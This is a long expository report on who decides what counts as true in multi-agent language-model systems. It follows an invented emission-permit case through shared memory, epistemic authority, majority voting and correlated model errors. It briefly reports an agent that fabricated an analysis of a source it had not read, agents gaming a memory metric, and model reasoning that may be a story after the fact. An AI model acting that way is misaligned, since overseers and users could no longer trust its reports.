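# Who decides what counts as true in a multi-agent AI system, and whether symbolic grounding can settle it

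## The question and a worked case

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, or agents, that split a task between them and pass results to one another. In most current systems, each agent runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Many of these systems keep a shared record of accepted statements that every agent can read and add to. Sooner or later two agents make conflicting statements, and an arbiter has to determine which one the others will work from. The arbiter may be a person, a vote, another model or a fixed rule. Some arbiters rely on epistemic authority, which means that others have reason to accept a claim because of its source. Symbolic grounding is a proposed alternative in which software translates claims into a formal language and uses fixed rules to check them against stated premises.

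### Agents and the record they share

A language model on its own returns text. To make an agent, developers run the model in a loop, which *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as observation, reasoning and action. They commonly add role instructions, tools and a memory. They can then connect several agents in different ways. *DiLLS* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in such systems, lists hierarchies, direct exchange between equals, control by one central agent, and a shared message pool. In Magentic-One, a central orchestrator directs web agents, file agents and coders. In MetaGPT, the agents take what they need from the shared message pool.

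*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examined simple chains of agents, such as researcher, analyst, writer, reviewer, in which each agent receives only its predecessor's text. It gets no source documents, confidence scores or provenance (the record of where a claim came from and through whom it passed). In financial analysis, the probability that an invented statement escaped later correction rose from 24.6% to 89.3% across the hand-overs. The paper attributes this to checkable figures turning into confident narrative along the way.

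Giving every agent the same record to consult may not solve this, because the entries can conflict. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) traces the move from private memories and message-passing, which produced duplicated work and fragmented context, to shared databases, documents and "blackboards". In the system described in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents have no private memory and communicate only through a shared board, where each chooses what to write. One of the predefined roles is conflict-resolver, so the designers evidently expected conflicting claims on the board.

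*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) defines a write to shared memory as five items: the agent that made it, the content, the scope (who may see it), its place in time, and its provenance. None of these items records whether the content is true. The failures the paper lists include contradictory entries that remain retrievable side by side and entries that nobody can trace to an origin.

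Once an entry is in the shared record, later agents reason from it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described a similar process in conversation. When the parties accept an assertion, its content joins their common ground and the later conversation presupposes it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pragmatics*). A shared record extends this process to agents that took no part in the original exchange and may never see the objections to it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence only because the retrieval system ranks it higher. If the starting entry is false, the error can spread to the whole group, and *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats the resulting false consensus as a stable state of the system rather than a passing fluctuation.

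Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, measured how closely a model's answers follow a shared memory store. Six agents worked on invented scenarios for six rounds using the same store, and a separate model then answered a question from the store alone. When the store held one false claim and no competing true claim, the model repeated the false claim in 97 to 99% of answers, depending on the model family, over 553 trials. When the store also held a true claim, only 15% of 160 answers gave just the false value, though another 46 answers gave both values.

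The first result is less damning than it sounds, because the answering model had no other source and abstained whenever the store was empty. Repeating the entry was close to what the set-up required. But many deployed agents are in much the same position, and when an agent depends wholly on the record, whatever determines the entry also in effect determines the answer.

### A factory and its permit

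This report uses one invented case throughout. The claim is "The plant broke its emission limit in March". The permit reads "shall not exceed 50" units, without specifying whether this means the monthly mean or any single day. A sensor agent reports a March mean of 52. A contractor's report gives 48, and two other agents repeat that report. A human inspector knows that someone recalibrated the sensor on 20 March.

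Should the claim go into the record? An agent that later drafts a letter to the regulator would rely on the answer and probably not recheck it.

### True, believed, justified, accepted

Four properties of the claim are easy to run together here. It is true if the plant did break its limit, whatever anyone thinks or writes. (This supposes that "break its limit" has a definite meaning, which the permit does not quite supply.)

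On the functionalist account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, to believe something is to be in a state that is typically caused by perception and inference and typically leads to assertions and plans. Whether software can be in such a state is disputed. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that some scholars deny AI systems have justified beliefs in the way humans do. The paper sets the dispute aside and defines an epistemic AI agent by its conduct, as one that pursues goals such as gaining knowledge or avoiding error without sustained human input, and that shapes the information around it. That definition is enough for the plant case, because we can ask what should happen to the sensor agent's report without establishing what the agent believes.

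A person or agent is justified in believing a claim when they have good enough grounds for it, but good grounds can support a falsehood. The LessWrong essay *What are we actually evaluating when we say a belief tracks* gives the example of Chris, who judges a sheet of ice safe to cross. He has all the information he could reasonably have had, and the group gets over. Half an hour later, on the way back, the ice cracks along a flaw nobody had noticed. His judgment was false from the start, and the crack changed only what he had reason to think. An agent that has seen only the contractor's report may likewise be justified but wrong about the 48.

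An agent can also be right partly by luck. Suppose the sensor was reading high, the real mean was 51, and the permit does concern the monthly mean. An agent that relied on the figure of 52 would then have a justified, true belief that the plant broke its limit. Edmund Gettier used cases of this kind in 1963 to argue against defining knowledge as justified true belief, and they are still the standard objection.

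Acceptance is closer to an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepting something means deciding to stop inquiring and act as though the matter were closed, though new evidence can reopen it. A scientist can accept a theory as a basis for research without thinking it literally true. Someone about to climb a ladder may believe it is stable but not accept this before checking, because a fall could injure them. Groups also accept things, and they can be wrong. The encyclopedia's entry *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of two people whose common ground includes the claim that Napoleon was Greek.

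In a multi-agent system, accepting a claim means adding it to the shared record. Li and colleagues give their admission policies four options: promote the claim to the shared record, request evidence, keep the claim private to the agent, or abstain. Only promotion changes what the other agents can read. The policy has to be applied without information about whether the claim is true, since a system with that information would not need a policy. It has to use other information, such as how many sources support the claim or what kind of sources they are.

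The question "who decides what is true?" can only sensibly mean who decides whether the record will treat the claim as settled. A person, a model or a rule can make that decision, but it doesn't change what came out of the plant in March.

The exception is the view that acceptance makes a claim true, which is plausible in some settings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer rules. A defender could say that breaking a permit, unlike a temperature, is a legal status that a competent body confers by its ruling. Even rulings that look mechanical may involve more than reporting. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026) argues that a baseball umpire interprets the rules in light of shared practices and unwritten principles. But Hart thought that courts have some discretion without playing this game, as *Hart on Judicial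 Discretion* explains. A ruling can be final and still be mistaken if there is a rule it was supposed to apply. The view is most plausible for the word "exceed", since a ruling might fix a meaning that the permit left open, but it does badly with 52 against 48, because no ruling changes what the plant emitted.

### What follows from what

Some terms from logic help locate the disagreement. A premise is a statement that an argument starts from. An argument is valid when its conclusion cannot be false if all its premises are true, and sound when it is valid and all its premises are true. A contradiction is a claim together with its denial.

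The premises "the March mean was 52" and "the permit forbids a monthly mean above 50" imply that the plant broke its limit. If the first premise gave the mean as 48 instead, and the permit forbade nothing else, the premises would imply that the plant kept within its limit. Both arguments are valid, but at most one is sound, because a month has only one mean. It could also be that neither is sound, since the real mean may have been 51, or the permit may concern single days. Someone who checks only the steps will pass both arguments and still not know which conclusion to record.

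### Four disputes in one claim

The obvious dispute is over the measurement. The inspector knows the sensor was recalibrated, which bears on the 52 but does not show whether the earlier readings were wrong or in which direction. If the sensor read too high by a constant amount on each of the nineteen days before 20 March and correctly afterwards, and every day counts equally, an excess of about 3.3 units would put the true mean at the limit, and about 6.5 would put it at the contractor's 48. If the sensor had been reading too low, the true mean was above 52 and the case against the plant is stronger. The recalibration may also have introduced an error. A careful agent would check the readings from before and after the recalibration, and the technician's notes, before using the monthly figure.

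Which sources are independent is also in dispute. If each source counts once, the contractor's report and the two agents that repeat it make three for 48 against one for 52. But if the two agents only passed the report along, they measured nothing, and Li and colleagues observe that an agent restating a retrieved belief adds agreement without adding independent evidence. The count is then one against one. Even those two sources may not be independent, because the case doesn't specify how the contractor arrived at 48. If the figure came from the same sensor's log with a correction applied, both figures come from one instrument and the only dispute is over the correction.

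The dispute over the meaning of "exceed" matters only if the monthly mean was 48. If the mean was 52, at least one day must have reached 52, so the plant broke its limit on either reading. If the mean was 48, the plant complied on the monthly reading, but the mean does not show whether it complied on the single-day reading, since a month averaging 48 may or may not contain a day at 60. The contractor's figure could therefore be accurate and still not clear the plant. Two agents might also record "the plant broke its limit" and "the plant kept within its limit" without contradicting each other, if one meant single days and the other meant the monthly mean.

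The remaining dispute is over who may rule, and one arbiter may not be right for every question. The inspector knows something about the instrument that none of the reports mentions, which is a reason to listen to her on the measurement. That doesn't particularly qualify her to settle what the permit means, which looks more like a question for the regulator or a court. A good provenance log might show whether the two agents merely copied the contractor, without any need for an expert.

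If nobody assigns the job of deciding what counts as true, the software does it by default. Margalit and colleagues found this in MemClaw, a commercial memory service that they tested in live operation. Its contradiction detector was meant to let a newer entry replace an older one that it contradicted. But a filter for near-duplicates ran first and could reject the newer entry before it reached the detector. "The March mean was 52" and "The March mean was 48" differ by a single number, so a system built that way could keep whichever arrived first.

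## Who has the final say on a claim

Suppose only one agent in the plant-monitoring system, the orchestrator, can write to the shared record. The inspector has information about the recalibration but cannot enter anything. The orchestrator has only the reports, but the letter-drafting agent will use whatever figure the orchestrator enters. Someone could say that either of them has "authority" over the March figure, but the word would mean having the relevant information in the inspector's case and controlling the record in the orchestrator's.

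### Knowing best and holding write access

The inspector's authority, if she has any, is epistemic. Jäger (2022), in the handbook survey *Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes several accounts of such authority. On a subjective account, a person is an authority for you if you believe she is in a substantially better position than you to get at the truth about some matter. On an objective account, she must be in that position, whatever you believe. Jäger prefers accounts that require both the belief and its truth. The word "substantially" excludes trivial gaps. We would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority can also lapse. If a doctor whose advice used to be sane tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, you should stop treating her as your medical authority.

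An authority need not be an expert. Jäger mentions a grandmother who can tell a child how fish breathe without being an expert on fish, and a caller from another part of the world who can tell you the sun is shining there. The inspector is like the caller. She may know no more about gas sensors than the contractor does, but she knows one fact about this sensor that the contractor doesn't. That is a reason to take her word on the recalibration, but not yet on how inaccurate the earlier readings were.

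Write access is closer to what philosophers call practical authority, the power to give others reasons to act. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, illustrates the difference with traffic law. An order to drive on the left can create a duty that nobody had before, but a speaker cannot create reasons for belief in this way. If she has no good grounds for what she says, her statement gives hearers only a misleading reason to believe it. Insofar as they rely on trust in her alone, their belief can be no better supported than hers.

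If the orchestrator enters 48 in the record, and the system's rules require agents to work from the record, the drafting agent has a reason to put 48 in the letter but no more evidence about the emissions than the orchestrator had. That evidence may be three reports that all trace back to one contractor.

The same person can hold both kinds of authority. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who holds executive power because she knows more than others about fires. A designer could likewise let the inspector write claims about the sensor. It can also make sense to give someone the power to close a question when nobody knows best, because letters must go out by a deadline. But an entry of "48" looks the same whether its writer knew the answer or just had to enter something.

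### The argument for deference

If the orchestrator recognises that the inspector knows best about the sensor, it could add her word to its other evidence or rely on her word alone. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended the second, more radical option for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012).

Raz starts from what he calls the normal justification thesis. The usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would comply better with the reasons you already have by following her directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Zagzebski's counterpart concerns truth. I am justified in taking someone's belief as authoritative if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to believe truly and avoid error by believing what she believes than by working it out myself. From there the argument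 runs roughly as follows:

1. On questions of this kind, the authority gets the truth more often than I do.
2. I should form my belief in the way that makes truth most likely and error least likely.
3. If I weigh her word against my own reasons, then either my reasons never change the outcome, in which case they are idle, or they sometimes lead me to overrule her.
4. When I overrule her, I fall back on my own, higher rate of error.
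5. So I do best if her word replaces my reasons.

Philosophers call this view preemptionism because the authority's word preempts the other person's own reasons. According to Zagzebski, the person can remember those reasons but should stop basing the belief on them.

An example with invented numbers shows why the argument is attractive. Say the inspector is right on 90 of every 100 yes-or-no questions about sensors, the orchestrator is right on 70, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and she will be right on 27 of those. If the orchestrator always follows her, it makes 10 errors. If it gives its own reasons some weight by overruling her in a random quarter of their disagreements, it makes about 15.

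### What the argument leaves out

Keren accepts that authorities can preempt our reasons but thinks this argument for it fails. Raz illustrated the argument with a decision about whether to sell shares, where failing to decide amounts to not selling. But someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. With the numbers above, the orchestrator could follow the inspector whenever they agree and withhold judgment whenever they don't. It would make 3 errors rather than 10, but reach only 63 correct answers rather than 90. Withholding gives up 27 correct answers to avoid 7 errors, so it is the better policy if one error does more harm than about four correct answers do good.

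A shared record also has this third option, since an admission policy can leave a claim undecided or require more evidence. The option may not exist for the letter to the regulator, because missing the deadline has much the same effect as deciding not to report. Preemption therefore looks better for some of the acts that depend on the record than for the record itself.

A claim also isn't justified just because it comes from the better source. Keren imagines Al, who knows that he will probably get a question wrong and that Sue is only slightly less likely to. Al shouldn't believe Sue just because his alternatives are worse. He would need grounds for thinking that she has good reasons for her view. Likewise, if neither the sensor nor the contractor's method was any good in March, choosing the better one doesn't justify an entry.

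Step 4 is also weak, because it holds only if my judgment is no better than usual in the cases where I overrule the authority. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated a route and an altitude for a long flight. His instructor called the plan nonsense, gave him a different route, refused to explain and took off. Bocheński followed, but nothing in the story shows that the instructor had considered his reasons. In the plant case, the sensor's manufacturer might vouch for the figure of 52 without knowing about the recalibration. The manufacturer may be right about its sensors far more often than the inspector, but she would still be foolish to ignore the recalibration.

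Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann reply to such cases by limiting the authority's domain. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear night and sees nothing. The layperson's method is then as good as the astronomer's, so on their view the question has left the astronomer's domain and there is no authority left to defer to. Jäger answers that the same would have to hold if the layperson did see the comet. The astronomer would then lose her authority by being right, which is absurd. His objection seems fair, because the reply protects the thesis by shrinking the authority's domain whenever deference would give the wrong result.

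Preemption is also disputed when the orchestrator and the authority agree. If the inspector says the earlier readings were too high, and the orchestrator already had a separate reason to think so, under preemption it must stop relying on that reason. Katherine Dormandy objects that two reasons support a claim better than one. If *a* is the authority's word and *r* is an independent reason for *p*, then Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) is greater than Pr(*p* | *a*). Preemptionists worry about double counting, since the authority may already have used *r*. Jäger doubts that anyone can make this worry precise, because "she believes it partly because of *r*" is a different reason from *r* itself. The reasons are different, but her belief may add little support beyond *r*. If the inspector based her view entirely on the sensor's log, an orchestrator that treats her view and the log as two independent findings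 makes the same mistake as one that counts the contractor's report three times.

Jennifer Lackey rejects preemption altogether. She argues that someone raised among white supremacists or terrorists will choose authorities who share those views, and may conscientiously judge them the best guide to the truth. Preemption would then preserve the false beliefs, because the reasons that might have corrected them no longer count. Grundmann points to checks that need no knowledge of the subject: other authorities may disagree, the supposed authority may make logical mistakes, or the claim may conflict with findings in other disciplines. Jäger notes that a sufficiently corrupt community may offer none of these checks. He argues instead that the leaders of such a community aren't in a better position to know anything, so on an objective account they were never authorities. Hexsel defends a narrower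 version of preemption against Lackey and argues that people who accept it need not be defenseless against predatory authorities.

Jäger concedes that the objective account doesn't help anyone who has already picked the wrong authority. This is most of the difficulty for a shared record. The orchestrator can only go by signs of reliability, because it has no list of who really is in a better position. Developers may have tuned all its fellow agents to respond to the same signs.

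Jäger's main positive objection concerns understanding. A good teacher wants pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than drop their reasons and adopt her conclusions. Similarly, if the orchestrator records "sensor unreliable before 20 March, per inspector" and discards the readings behind the dispute, nobody can use the episode to recognise the same fault in June.

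Keren also argues for preemption on the grounds that checking everything a speaker says against your own evidence means you don't trust her, just as installing cameras all over the house as a precaution means you don't trust the babysitter. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, and that you can be less vigilant without giving up vigilance altogether. He and several others allow preemption in some circumstances, for example when one party is clueless and the other is known to be highly reliable. That scope seems right here. The orchestrator has no evidence of its own on whether someone recalibrated the sensor, so it may as well take the inspector's word outright. It does have the readings, and should use them to judge the size of the error.

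### Whether software can be an epistemic authority

So far, the software has deferred to the inspector. The roles could be reversed, since a model that analyses sensor faults might well outperform any human inspector.

One conceptual obstacle, as Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, is that philosophers usually define an epistemic authority as someone who informs others by testimony, and most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate. Current AI systems probably have no such intentions. Rico Hauswald, whose 2025 paper on artificial epistemic authorities is the usual starting point, accepts that a language model cannot be a witness in the classical sense. According to Marinov (2026), in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, Hauswald responds by widening the concept, arguing that AI systems can play much the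 same role as an authority and that reliable indications that they produce correct results in the relevant field justify relying on them.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine take the opposite side in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They hold that high accuracy is not enough for genuine expertise, which, in Marinov's summary of their view, also requires understanding and certain intellectual abilities. They grant that AI systems can have partial expertise, and suggest that a human and a system working together might, under some conditions, jointly count as an expert. Bell thinks that revising the definition, as Hauswald does, doesn't help much with the questions people need to answer. He proposes treating the system as if it were a human testifier for a particular question, and checking which similarities between the two matter to that question.

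Bell's proposal suits the plant case because the orchestrator has to determine when to rely on the fault-analysis model's output, not whether the model has beliefs. The earlier arguments about preemption apply even more strongly here. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, grants that some AI systems are epistemic authorities but argues that their outputs should not preempt a user's own reasons. Because such a system is often right, users may assume that its output already reflects their reasons when it doesn't. If the system gives no reasons for its verdict, a user who drops her own is left with none.

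Lange's further claim that AI systems show none of the usual signs of error, such as hesitation or visible reasoning, is too strong for language models, which do produce hedges and can write out reasoning. But Marchal and colleagues warn that such reasoning can be a plausible story for a predetermined output, so these signs may not be much use.

Lange's alternative treats the output as one reason among others. The user defers unless the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. In the plant case, the sensor agent plausibly didn't consider the recalibration, and the meaning of "exceed" lies outside its domain. The contractor's disagreement also counts if the contractor is about as reliable. So the orchestrator should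 not simply defer to the 52. When none of the conditions applies, though, Lange's user believes what a preemptionist would, so the practical difference is mostly that Lange's user checks the conditions first.

Marchal and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind and Google Research, start from the other end and ask what an agent would need to be like for people to rely on it. They propose three properties:

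- **Competence.** The agent should be able to separate established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and explain why a debate exists. It should also carry a new fact through to other facts that depend on it, and check the whole chain through which information reached it.
- **Falsifiability.** The agent should supply an audit trail of its evidence and methods, show how it weighed conflicting evidence, and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
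- **Virtuous behaviour.** The agent should avoid false statements, be honest about the limits of its knowledge, and revise its views. Whether it has any inner virtue doesn't matter on this account, provided the behaviour is reliable.

Falsifiability is probably the most useful of these for a record. A sensor agent that met the standard would report "52, over the limit" and add that the conclusion fails on the monthly reading if the sensor read more than about 3.3 units too high before 20 March. The inspector could then see at once what her information bears on. But the standard is a proposal for how agents should behave, and Marchal and colleagues describe honesty and truthfulness in current models as limited and brittle.

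Two agents that both met the standard could still disagree. Marinov, following Hauswald, calls this the user/2-AI problem and models it on the older problem of a novice who must choose between two experts. Two apparently reliable systems give different answers, and the user cannot tell from the answers which is right. Hauswald advises assessing both systems' reliability further. Marinov argues that consulting another model can reveal a discrepancy but cannot establish which claim is true, and leaves the final decision to the human researcher, who must answer for it if it is wrong. Because of that accountability, the researcher may be the right person to decide even if less accurate than either model.

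### Speakers, record-keepers, arbiters and rule-setters

In a real system, at least four roles affect whether a claim gets into the record. A speaker makes the claim. A record-keeper stores it with its provenance and returns it to other agents. An arbiter decides whether to accept it, and somebody sets the rules the arbiter follows.

One component can fill several of these roles, sometimes without anyone intending it. The conflict-resolver in the blackboard system mentioned earlier was designed to be an arbiter. MemClaw's near-duplicate filter was only meant to do housekeeping for the record-keeper, but it could end up acting as an arbiter too. The rule-setter in MemClaw was whoever decided how similar two entries had to be to count as near-duplicates and which check ran first. That person may never have heard of the plant, but still has more say over "52" and "48" than anyone who knows about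 it.

The rule-setter's influence is easy to miss because the rule-setter acts before any dispute arises. A developer who writes "the newest entry wins", "instruments outrank summaries" or "go with the majority" settles many future disputes without looking at any of them.

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to decide which memories persist and presents them as design choices rather than a ranking. The table shows how they relate to the roles of arbiter and rule-setter.

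| How memories persist | Arbiter | Rule-setter | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | None; the system keeps what agents write | Developer, by default | False entries persist |
| Automatic | A test or metric | Whoever chose the metric | Agents satisfy the metric and miss its purpose |
| Constitutional or hybrid | Software applying written principles | The people who wrote the principles | Gaps in the principles |
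| Human-ratified | An operator or governance process | Often the same operator or process | Bottlenecks and operator bias |

The proposed design separates private from shared memory. Each agent has a local memory, private by default, that preserves what makes it useful in its role. A shared institutional memory holds the events, principles and decisions that should affect more than one agent. A claim can enter shared memory only with evidence that others can inspect, a review, and ratification by a named person or process. Two other stores hold archived material and the state of current projects, and these don't need full ratification. If a ratified entry turns out to be false, the system keeps it but marks it as superseded, so that both the error and its correction stay visible. Human judgment or an explicit governance process has the final say in conflicts.

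Under this design, the sensor agent could keep its figure of 52 in local memory, and the contractor's figure of 48 could stay in the project store. Neither figure would become an accepted claim that the plant broke its limit or complied with it until someone with the power to ratify that claim had looked at the evidence.

Cuadros and colleagues base this on one running system. When they counted, it had 12 event records, 10 of them ratified, and 8 principles, all ratified by the system's operator. Before the rules were in place, an automatic memory file collected three plausible but false entries, which survived until an audit. Later, reviewers rejected a defective version of the system's registry and passed a revised one. Even with the rules in place, an agent fabricated an analysis of a source it had not read. In response, the operator adopted a principle that agents should abstain rather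 than invent.

These cases show that people can run such a scheme and that it leaves a trail, but not that it makes the record more accurate. Cuadros and colleagues say they made no controlled comparison and cannot give an error rate even for the ungoverned period, because nobody counted the total number of entries. They also leave open what happens when ratifiers disagree or when the operator cannot judge the subject. The second case repeats the inspector's problem, where one person has the power to ratify and another knows about the sensor.

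### The case against a central arbiter

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against having a central arbiter at all. The paper is about using AI to police misinformation in democracies, but much of it also applies to multi-agent systems. It objects to treating an AI system as better informed than the people it regulates and letting it decide which information they may see. The system will make mistakes, its builders can test only a small sample of its decisions, and it restricts the open argument that would expose the mistakes that testing misses.

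Expert consensus could guide the system, but according to the paper, a consensus may leave out dissenters, reflect a practical compromise rather than agreement about the facts, or change. The philosopher Peter Vickers has listed 30 scientific facts that should last, such as that the Sun is a star. Most questions people argue about in politics are not of this kind, and neither is the question of whether one sensor read too high in March.

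The paper's alternative is for human intermediaries to challenge one another's claims. These are people and groups who carry information from experts to the public, such as journalists, podcasters and civil society groups. They know what particular audiences worry about, and they have rivals who will attack their errors. AI would be one more fallible intermediary, as open to challenge as the rest. People would come to trust a claim because it had survived the strongest available criticism.

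The paper raises what it calls the symmetry problem, the objection that bad intermediaries can copy whatever good ones do to win trust. It admits that nothing reliably separates the two in advance, so it keeps every source open to revision. This is honest, but it leaves the central claim rather vulnerable. The paper also describes how free debate can lead a majority to give up a true belief for a false one, and it offers no measurements to show that rival intermediaries do better, calling their advantages "plausible to presume".

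Another problem for a shared record is that disputes don't end. Newspapers can argue about the plant for years, but the drafting agent needs a figure this week. Someone must decide when to stop arguing for now, and that makes them an arbiter, if a modest one. The record can still stay open to challenge. The orchestrator could enter 48 as the working figure and attach the inspector's objection, so that a later agent sees both.

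### Choosing the reliable source

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* also describes a circular problem that affects both central arbiters and their rivals. Engineers building a system to detect misinformation need to know that the items they have labelled as misinformation are labelled correctly, which means knowing that the process that selected them was reliable. But to find out whether the process was reliable, they need to know whether the items it selected were misinformation. They can't begin without an independent way to check either the items or the process.

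Deference is circular in the same way. Zagzebski asks me to defer when I conscientiously judge that someone else is more likely to be right, so I choose my authority using the same judgment whose weakness was my reason for deferring. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a related tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. A track record is often a way out, but someone or something must first determine which past answers were right.

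In the plant case, the orchestrator would trust the figure of 52 if it could establish that the sensor was accurate before 20 March. It could check this by comparing the sensor's readings with the true emissions, but its only information about those emissions comes from the sensor and the contractor, and the two disagree. If it asks the inspector to choose between them, it then has to establish that she chooses well.

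Suppose that the technician, before adjusting the sensor on 20 March, had tested it with a gas of known concentration and recorded the reading. That record would be evidence of whether the sensor was reading high, and by how much. The orchestrator could use it without first deciding whether to believe the sensor agent or the contractor, though it would still have to trust the label on the gas cylinder.

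## Agreement among agents as a test of truth

If the technician left no calibration record, the orchestrator could ask several agents whether the March mean was above 50 and enter the majority answer. It wouldn't have to work out which source was most reliable. An eighteenth-century theorem gives conditions under which this works very well, but groups of language models often don't meet them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

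The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It assumes an odd number of voters choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

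Suppose five voters are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right, which has probability

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.837.

So the group is right about 83.7% of the time, and a group of nine would be right about 90.1%. But if each of the five voters were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 32% of the time, less often than a single voter.

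The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as "Was the March mean above 50?" The question "What does 'exceed' mean in this permit?" may not have one yet. If it doesn't, a large majority for the monthly interpretation would show only that most agents interpret the word that way.

### Shared errors

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A standard formula from statistics shows what its absence costs. Suppose *n* sources measure the same quantity, each with the same error variance σ². If their errors are independent, the average of their measurements has variance σ²/*n*. If the errors have an average correlation of *r* between pairs, the variance of the average is (σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The average is then as precise as the average of this many independent sources:

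*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With nine sources and *r* = 0.44, this comes to 9/4.52, or about two. Adding more sources hardly helps, because the value cannot exceed 1/*r*, about 2.3 here.

Suppose the contractor in the plant case took its own measurement, and that it was as accurate as the sensor's. The contractor's report and its two copies have a correlation of 1 with one another and 0 with the sensor's report, so the average correlation over the six pairs is 0.5. The formula gives 4/2.5, or 1.6 independent sources. If the orchestrator dropped the copies, it would have two. The copies make the average of the reports less precise because they give the contractor's measurement three times the weight of the sensor's. They also move that average from 50 to 49.

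The formula concerns the variance of an average. It doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote, which can differ a great deal between panels with the same number of effective votes. For example, two panels might each have nine voters who are right 70% of the time, with an average correlation of about 0.43. The formula gives both panels about two effective votes. In the first panel, all nine voters give the same member's answer on three questions in seven and answer independently on the rest, and the majority is right about 81.5% of the time. In the second, every voter gets the easy half of the questions right, but on the hard half each is right only 40% of the time, independently of the others. That majority is right about 63.3% of the time, less often than a single voter.

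*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli treated the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation where voters had the same individual error patterns but shared only the errors caused by the pairs' difficulty, the majority was right on about 94%.

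On two other datasets of sentence pairs, the panel had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and the best single model beat it on both. The correlation of 0.44 used above comes from another test, in which the models chose the better of two responses.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the original 1,000 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the models had erred independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

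Mixing models from different companies may not fix this. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Giving more accurate models more weight raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, to 72.2%.

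Kohli used the majority human answer as the standard, so when a sentence is ambiguous, models that agree with one another against most annotators may have found another reasonable reading. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The models tested are no longer their developers' latest, and newer ones may share more errors or fewer. Even so, it would be unwise to treat five agents that run on one model as five opinions about the permit, because they would probably all read "shall not exceed 50" the same way.

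### Majorities that contradict themselves

Even when agents vote independently, a record of the majority's answers can be inconsistent. Suppose the plant may have had a temporary exemption in March, so the agents have to judge whether the limit applied. They agree that the plant broke the limit if and only if the limit applied and the mean was above 50. Three agents answer as follows.

| | The mean was above 50 | The limit applied | The plant broke the limit |
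|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permit agent | Yes | No | No |
| Contractor's agent | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the orchestrator enters all three majority verdicts, an agent that reads the premises will report a breach to the regulator, and an agent that reads the conclusion won't.

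The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, and in 2002 they proved that it isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers groups of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, a compound such as "both are true", and the denials of all of these. It assumes that a rule for combining their judgments should meet four conditions:

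- It works for any set of judgments the members might hold, provided each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
- It treats the members as interchangeable, so that only the pattern of judgments matters and not who holds which.
- It treats all propositions alike. The group's verdict on each depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
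- Its output is complete and consistent, and includes whatever follows from what it includes.

No rule meets all four conditions, so a designer has to give up at least one. Designers who let a single arbiter's judgments always prevail give up equal treatment of the members. Those who let the record leave questions undecided give up completeness. For example, if the orchestrator required more than two thirds of the agents to agree, it would accept none of the three verdicts above. Logicians have also developed formal methods for merging inconsistent sets of beliefs.

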